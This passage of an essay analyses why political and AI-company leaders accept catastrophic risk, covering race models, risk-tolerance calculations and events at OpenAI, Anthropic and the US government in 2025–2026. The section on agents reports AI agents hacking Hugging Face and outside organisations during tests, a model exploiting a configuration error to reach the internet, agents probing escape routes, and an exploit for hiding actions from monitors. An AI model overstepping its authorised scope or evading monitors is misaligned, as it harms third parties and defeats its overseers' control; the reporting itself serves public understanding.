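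Suppose war would do 100 units of harm to each of two leaders, while retreat would do 30 to Leader A and 20 to Leader B. If each expects the other to give way unless war comes first, A will stand firm at any risk of war below 30% and B at any risk below 20%. At a risk of 25%, B retreats and A wins, because retreat would hurt A more even though war would hurt both equally. A leader who would lose office by retreating can therefore make more believable threats, which is one way that fear of removal can endanger other countries as well as his own.

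The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known case. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to deter an American invasion and partly to offset a much larger American missile force. President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. The blockade could not remove the missiles already there, but it raised the risk of a clash until Khrushchev backed down. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two.

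Neither leader fully controlled the danger. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

The stakes for Kennedy were partly political. He had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and congressional elections were weeks away. On a recording from the first day of meetings, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, describes the missiles as more a domestic political problem than a military one, though the military chiefs disagreed.

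Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for Kennedy's public promise not to invade Cuba and secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Within a year the two governments had set up a hotline and, with Britain, agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The crisis is strong evidence that leaders will knowingly accept a shared risk of catastrophe to gain an advantage. Kennedy and Khrushchev's interest in limits that applied to both sides suggests that rivalry explains more of their behaviour than a desire for control does.

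### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Others want the United States to be first to superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all such work.

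Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to build superintelligence are good reasons to avoid it. Two of these assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both are true, a rival government would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. It would have less reason to attack if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be close and nobody could count on winning.

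Losing control of the AI would be just as dangerous, because an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when it would probably be hardest to control.

Katzke and Futerman also warn that even a controllable superintelligence would give the people in charge of it enormous power at home, which could end democracy in the winning country. That is a good reason for citizens to oppose a race to build it, but not necessarily for those who expect to be in charge. Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single actor that wants to survive, but a president might gain from a race that harms his country, much as the biased leader in Jackson and Morelli's model gains from a war.

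If the paper's assumptions about states are correct, the race is what it calls a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state would rather have both sides hold back than race alone, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would rather race alone. In the table, higher numbers are better for the state that is choosing.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
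| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma, with these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections could therefore prevent a race in the trust dilemma by making each side confident enough that the other will hold back.

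Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This is one of their weaker claims, because the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public and can use similar chips for both. Still, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) offers governments another reason to hesitate. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that starts a race may create the rival it feared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

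### When rivals might hold back

Recent models disagree about whether the fear of a shared disaster can stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it cannot, because each side faces the same expected harm from the disaster whichever option it chooses. Suppose a company head believes that advanced AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it, and that somebody certainly will. If he stops, the risk is still 30% and he loses his chance of winning. He would carry on for the same reason if the risk were 80%. The argument fails if his restraint would reduce the risk, perhaps by giving safety researchers more time or making it easier for others to slow down.

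A state may think a catastrophe would be worse than losing the race, even if losing means subjection. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this by letting the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of winning. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of experts.

In a simplified example, a safe victory scores 1, subjection to the winner scores 0 and a catastrophe scores −C. If two equally matched states both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. If a state that breaks the pause would win nine times in ten, and each win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, breaking the pause is worth 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C). Keeping the pause is then better once C is above about 2. If losing were less terrible and scored 0.3, keeping the pause would be better once C was above about 1.1.

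Roussel and colleagues likewise find that pausing becomes more attractive as the winner's advantage shrinks. When a catastrophe would do great but not overwhelming harm, both states may prefer a joint pause but race anyway because they don't trust each other. In other cases, the leading state would pause and the one behind would try to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues accept that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing as more people recognise the danger. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

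Companies can also adjust their pace in response to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research, even though each cares only about its own profits. At intermediate levels, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

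Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and by 15% if they stayed at the safe pace. If racing carried a constant annual risk of disaster above about 5%, both would be better off at the safe pace. They might still race if each expected the other to. Firms that underestimate the risk could also race when slowing down would be in their own interest.

Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a larger hidden lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that teams were safest when they knew nothing, but their teams chose once and could not respond to one another. Information about a rival is more useful for safety when a firm can respond to the rival's restraint by holding back too.

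Even without a rival, a firm might develop AI too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, harm to other people that the firm does not count, and the prize for beating a competitor. Only the prize would disappear if the competitor dropped out, so a company that sincerely blames its rivals for its haste might still not slow down enough for everyone else's safety.

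### How much risk growth is worth

Some people would accept a risk of catastrophe from AI even if they had no rivals, because they expect AI to make the world much richer and healthier. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked how much risk to everyone's survival such benefits could justify. In his models, a planner decides for society whether to use AI, according to a summary of his lecture (Markus' Academy, 2023).

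In one example, AI produces growth of 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year. The acceptable total risk depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. Jones values a year of life today at about six times a year's consumption. On that scale, after T years of growth at rate g, a year of life is worth 6 + g × T. Using AI for another year adds g but puts everything at risk with probability δ, so people should stop when

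g = δ × (6 + g × T), which gives T = 1/δ − 6/g.

With annual growth of 10% and a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should stop taking the risk after 40 years, because they have more to lose as they get richer. By then, income would be about 55 times as high, and the total risk of extinction would have reached one in three. The Digital Speaker's *AI* also reports this gamble.

The result changes a great deal if the value of extra income falls faster as income rises. With a risk aversion of 2, a common assumption in economics, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. If a year of life is worth 6 today, it would be worth only 7 even with unlimited income.

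| How quickly extra income loses value | Annual extinction risk | Years of use | Rise in income | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Logarithmic utility | 2% | 0 | none | none |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |

Longer life can justify much more risk than higher income can, because extra years do not lose their value in the same way as extra consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, unlimited income would justify a single gamble with at most a 14% chance of extinction. Doubling everyone's remaining years at today's income would justify a chance of up to 50%, for people who value later years as much as earlier ones. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI reduces mortality.

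These results don't establish that anyone should take a one-in-three risk, because nobody knows whether AI would produce growth of 10% a year or what its annual risk would be. Being willing to accept a risk is also no reason to neglect cheap ways of reducing it. In later work, Jones concluded that even a selfish person should want more spent on AI safety.

### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

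The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-wrote the 2013 race model and has long warned about human extinction, so his recent argument for building superintelligence surprised some readers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine.

He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live for about 1,400 years. Suppose the only choice is to launch it now, with a probability x of killing everyone, or never. Launching increases life expectancy if

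(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Even someone who would accept a 97% risk rather than never launch should wait if the risk is falling fast enough. But some people die during the wait, so Bostrom calculates when the extra safety stops being worth the delay. His formula gives the following results for an initial risk of 50%, if people value all future years equally.

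| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Waiting achieves little if safety improves slowly, and need not last long if it improves quickly. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full use. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by pushing the work into secret military programmes.

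Bostrom counts only people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would count extinction as a far greater loss and should usually accept less risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder similarly argues that selfish people who value their own survival should take larger gambles than would be best for humanity. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

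Bostrom's argument also implies that people should disagree about when to launch AI. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better. A rich and healthy head of an AI company should prefer to wait longer than they would. If he wants to launch sooner, he may be concerned for other people's lives, but Bostrom also mentions glory, profit and influence as possible reasons.

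People who wanted only the benefits would not mind who provided them. In the race model, their e would be 0, and the leading team could take every precaution without fearing that they would overtake it. A wish to cure disease may therefore explain why someone accepts risk to avoid delay, but insisting on winning would require another reason, such as distrust of rivals' safety work or fear of what they would do with the power.

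### Who may accept the risk for everyone else

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper partly for not mentioning consent. He argues that a patient can agree to risky surgery for himself, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. He asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's people, and doubts that most of them would accept even a 1% chance of human extinction in the near future for the prospect of living to 1,000.

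Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls for democratic consent to the risks of AI, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not ask for each person's consent, as medicine does, because almost no large project could go ahead if everyone on Earth could veto a technology that affected them.

He also warns against approving each new model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. If companies accepted this risk for every release, and the risks were independent, the cumulative risk would pass 50% after 35 releases.

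A commenter on Häggström's newsletter replied that people have made most of history's decisions without a vote. That is true, but later generations could undo many of those decisions, unlike extinction. Bostrom's argument suggests a stronger reply, that delay also imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it. About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might live if superintelligence arrived sooner. Consent alone therefore doesn't settle how fast to develop superintelligence, although it counts against letting a few company heads decide.

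The limited polling evidence favours caution. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute survey in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. People might answer differently if the question included the prospect of a much longer life. A company head who believes the public would agree to the gamble could ask them first and abide by their answer.

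## What AI company leaders and governments have said and done

Several heads of AI companies have publicly estimated the chance that their technology will cause a catastrophe, and have kept building it. By contrast, most of the mortgage specialists who bought second homes in 2005 seem not to have expected a crash.

### How much danger company heads admit to

The figures in the table come from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, and from Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Altman has spoken of the danger without giving a figure.

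| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Altman | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| October 2023 | Amodei | 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| March 2024 | Musk | 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity |
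| February 2025 | Musk | 20% chance of annihilation |
| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% chance that things go really badly |

Anyone who gives such a figure can hardly claim later that he did not know of the danger. But a company head may not believe his own warning, since telling investors that his product could end civilisation also tells them that it is powerful. Altman's later warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing because he wrote in February 2015, before he had an AI company to promote, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

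The 25% risk is higher than the secure ruler in the break-even example would accept, but it isn't directly comparable because the formula uses only the risk that a leader's own bid creates. Amodei and Musk were estimating the danger from AI as a whole. Suppose a company head thinks the danger is 25% with his company in the race and 27% without it, because his rivals are more careless. He then believes that building AI lowers the risk by two percentage points. If he thinks the danger would fall to 15% without his company, he believes he is adding ten points. None of the statements in the table includes this comparison, so they show that these men knew of a danger but not how much of it they thought they were causing.

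### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

Private messages are better evidence than speeches, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of these messages public. Altman was already making the argument about rivals in May 2015, when he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google ought to do it first. That December, the two of them founded OpenAI as a nonprofit with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. The message is more credible than a speech would be, but Altman was trying to persuade a rich man to help him.

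Musk particularly feared DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the race model, a person who feels this way has a high e and will accept a lot of risk to avoid losing.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed far more money than a charity could raise, and they discussed setting up a company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board at first and be chief executive. He wrote in an email that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly.

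Sutskever replied for himself and Brockman on 20 September 2017, objecting that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. Musk had said he hated being a chief executive, yet he insisted on the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. Sutskever reminded him that they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, so it made no sense to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. In the same email he asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing.

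Musk ended the talks and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018. This comes close to the kind of refusal that would reveal a desire for control itself, because he could have supported a laboratory that shared his aims but that other people ran. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) quotes Altman's later remark that Musk wanted the world saved but "only if he can be the one to save it".

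Musk also had more ordinary reasons. An investor who provides most of the money usually expects some control, and he thought OpenAI had no chance against Google without far larger resources. Altman and Sutskever were negotiating against him, so their descriptions of his motives call for some caution. Musk's own comments to Tesla's investors in October 2025 are more useful. He told them he would not be comfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over it. He also said he didn't intend to spend the money from the enormous share award he was seeking. He wanted the votes, but said he needed them as protection against shareholders throwing him out.

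Money mattered to some of the founders as well. In a private journal from 2017, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the same period he was worrying about whether Musk was the leader he would choose. He could have been sincere about both concerns, and we can't tell from either which he would have given up if he had had to choose.

Musk asked for $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports that an antitrust question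 remained open.

### The board that could not dismiss its chief executive

OpenAI's founders had wanted a structure that no one person could dominate. By 2023 the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who told the US Senate in May that year that he held no shares in the company. On 17 November four of the six directors removed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

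In Weber's terms, the directors had the right to command but the staff would not obey. Altman, unlike the board, had kept the support of the people he needed, his winning coalition. Many employees were loyal to him, but they also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. These findings weaken the case that Altman put his position ahead of safety, as does his return without a seat on the board, which he regained only after the investigation. But Sutskever had written a long memo accusing him of a pattern of lying. According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI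 case has ruled against Elon Musk*, Musk's lawyers at the 2026 trial cited a former chief technology officer's description of Altman as someone who would tell two people opposite things.

The clearest effect was on OpenAI's governance. In 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, controlled by the nonprofit. The nonprofit's stake was then worth $130 billion, according to SFist. The nonprofit still has the formal power to replace the management, but any future director will know that most of the directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 lost their own seats when he returned.

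In February 2025 OpenAI's board also refused a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets from a group led by Musk. The refusal is weak evidence of how much Altman valued control, because the money would have gone to the nonprofit rather than to him. The directors also had reason to distrust Musk, who was suing OpenAI and running a competitor.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021 with an emphasis on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been unusually direct about the power AI companies now hold. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he listed AI companies among those who might use the technology to seize power, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. He pointed out that these companies control large data centres, know most about the models and could influence millions of users.

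Such frankness may disarm critics, so actions are a better guide to motives. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and a trust whose members hold no shares can choose most of the company's directors. If the founders keep their promise, it is evidence against greed as a motive. It is weaker evidence against a desire for control, because they can give away their wealth and still run the company.

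In 2023 Anthropic also promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. It dropped that pledge in a new policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish safety plans and regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind the company alone while its competitors raced ahead.

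If rivalry is the real reason Anthropic dropped its pledge, the company should hold back when it is well ahead, and the new policy at least allows for that. But the pledge had also become much harder to keep. In 2023 Anthropic was a small company with little revenue to lose by stopping. By 2026 its customers and investors expected a steady supply of better models. Nobody outside the company could enforce the old pledge, a weakness it shared with the rulers' promises that Acemoglu studied. A company would have dropped this pledge whether it had come to love its position or sincerely feared its rivals.

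### Agents that broke into other people's systems

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

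Both companies then held some work back, and both continued with the rest.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Hacking tests halted; riskier training paused for several weeks |
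| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in September |

The third OpenAI pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its closed environments, and it fixed the new ways out that they found. The company said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

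These pauses show that companies can stop for a while despite the race. OpenAI stopped without waiting for Anthropic or Google to do the same. But its pause lasted only 11 days, and it had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had reached other organisations' computers, which exposes a company to lawsuits and frightens customers. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

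Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more, because it gave up the income from a new flagship while its competitors kept releasing theirs. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model that hacks systems its users never mentioned would be hard to sell, however, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it. To show restraint for the public's sake, a company would have to hold back a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

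The companies' other decisions suggest the opposite. On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the highest danger level in its own rules on hacking. Two days later it began releasing the model, first to selected customers and with the most dangerous abilities restricted. OpenAI's leaders therefore released the model knowing it was dangerous. They may have trusted the restrictions, and defenders also need good tools to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI could have partly checked whether that trust was justified by letting outsiders test the safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

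None of the 2026 breaches came close to bringing down a wider system, and a company head could honestly treat them as ordinary security failures. But after these breaches, company heads can't easily plead ignorance about whatever happens next.

### Calls to slow the whole industry

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman promised that OpenAI would make the same commitment, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. Ten days later, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

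Amodei had asked for a common pace, not for Anthropic to stop alone, so that release does not make him a hypocrite. If rivals are his real reason for speed, he is right to ask for a limit on everyone, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did after the Cuban missile crisis.

A slower industry could also benefit a company that is already ahead. If the leader is six months ahead of its nearest competitor and every company halves its pace, the competitor needs a year to reach the leader's current position. The leader stays ahead for longer and spends less to do so. Smaller firms may also find it harder to pay for audits and evaluators. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The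 Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His agency is investigating several AI companies, so he is not neutral either.

The kind of limit a company requests can help separate the two motives. A cap on the largest models would restrain the leading companies and let others catch up, so a leading company gains little from proposing one. Expensive licences for everyone would do more to protect the leading companies. Amodei's embedded evaluators fall between the two, because they burden small companies but can also embarrass large ones, as METR and Redwood's findings did.

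Past statements by AI company leaders are a reason for caution about what they say now. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Chinese companies had become serious competitors by then, which may explain the change, but so may the arrival of a new administration hostile to regulation. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than the best then available. He had registered xAI less than two weeks earlier. He may have wanted a pause and started the company in case he didn't get one, but a pause would also have given xAI time to catch up.

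Employees made their own appeal in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Unlike their bosses, they would not be put in charge of anything if the industry slowed down. They are also prone to the shared denial that Bénabou described, so a public warning from them is worth more than the same words from a chief executive. But threatening to resign, as most of OpenAI's employees did in 2023, would give them far more influence over the pace than a letter does.

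### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The department had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", including these two. After talks failed, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the department's supply chain. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost immediately.

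The designation let the government keep Claude out of its contractors' work as well as its own. Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged both.

| Court | Decision | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, California, 27 August | For Anthropic | The law used required an adversary's threat, and the government had punished the company for speaking publicly |
| Federal appeals court, Washington, 25 September | For the government, two to one | The other law requires no bad intention, and it was reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation |

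Kelley's report *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) describes the California decision as a finding of "unlawful retaliation". The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Its majority thought the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unrelated to the company's campaigning, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The California injunction still stands, but the Department of War has stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic has challenged the September ruling, and contractors that rely on Claude meanwhile face legal risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation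 Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic's refusal looks like a sacrifice made on principle. The company gave up a contract worth up to $200 million and risked much more business with contractors. But it also won admirers, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. A less flattering reading is that Anthropic wanted to keep control of a decision. The government argued that soldiers could die if a supplier's model refused an order. A citizen who fears mass surveillance may welcome the refusal and still wonder why a private company should have to prevent such surveillance.

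The episode is evidence of how the government reacts to a limit on its own power. If the department had only wanted a dependable supplier, it could have ended the contract and hired another company. It went further and tried to keep Anthropic out of other firms' defence work. One explanation, which the appeals court accepted, is that Claude could also fail at a bad moment inside a contractor's system. Another is that Hegseth wanted to discourage other companies from setting conditions. The two courts disagreed about the motive despite working from the same facts, so the evidence doesn't support confident claims about it.

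In her introduction to *Oligarchic sovereignty*, Atal argues that technology magnates want to become sovereigns themselves and use the state to do it. In the same collection, Taggart and Schindler stress that governments conscript technology companies for national security. The Anthropic dispute fits Taggart and Schindler's view better, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could not keep its terms when a single customer with legal powers objected.

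### Trump's objections to guardrails

President Trump has given two reasons for resisting strict rules on AI. One is that the danger is imaginary. In September 2026 he told Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. The other is that China will have the technology if the United States does not. If Trump believes the danger is imaginary, he is not knowingly risking anything, but he may be if he is relying on the argument about China.

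In November, the interviewer Ross Douthat told Trump that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%. Trump replied that China would have it anyway and that the risk was less real than people said and could be managed, as Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Without private records, nobody can tell whether he has considered the danger and judged it small or has preferred not to consider it. He also said that China had no guardrails, which is wrong, since it has regulated generative AI since 2023. Because this mistake supports what he wants to do, it is weak evidence of honest ignorance.

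In the same interview, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put the country in "a deep second position" (*US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, The Indian Express). His party had just lost heavily in the midterm elections, and he said he would work with Democrats on the subject. If his position changed between September and November, domestic politics is a likelier cause than rivalry with China, which was as strong a rival in both months. The change may have been small, however, because *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) had reported on 13 September that he was not against some guardrails.

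In another remark, Trump said in September that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). This suggests that he would rather leave decisions about AI to the president than accept a law that would limit him and his successors. In December 2025 he had already signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge individual states' AI laws. Supporters of that order reasonably argue that fifty sets of rules would slow companies down without making anyone safer, but their case is weaker because no national law has followed.

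### A voluntary accord

The administration relied on an industry accord instead of a law. On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to review the results and make sure problems are fixed. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented this as working with companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic signed four days after losing to the government in the appeals court.

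Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January.

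Signing required little of the companies, so it is weak evidence of their sincerity. A company would have signed whether it wanted to be safe, avoid a law or please the president. The administration had its own reasons to prefer an accord. An accord lets the president claim to have acted, while a law would need votes in Congress and might slow American companies. But an accord also leaves the government relying on private firms to assess and control their own systems, which IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) identifies as a weakness.

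The directors' committees will face the same difficulty as OpenAI's old board. They can order management to fix a model, but they need managers, staff and investors to cooperate. A useful sign would be a company publishing an auditor's report that delays a profitable release, when it could have kept the report private.

In June the administration set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine powerful models before release, and in October it created a "Super Intelligence Force" that must report on the technology's risks and benefits within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The force is also considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. Liability could do more than the accord to make leaders careful, since it would expose them to more of the losses. However, damages can be awarded only after harm has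 occurred, and only if courts still function.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

If fear of China were the main reason for American haste, the US government should want limits that both countries can verify. It has taken a few steps in that direction. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese call them an AI dialogue.

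Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control. The new agreement is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which was on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

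The agreement requires little sacrifice from either leader, since a ruler who fears his own generals also has good reason not to let a machine start a war. Neither government has promised to slow AI development, and Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms could rent. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

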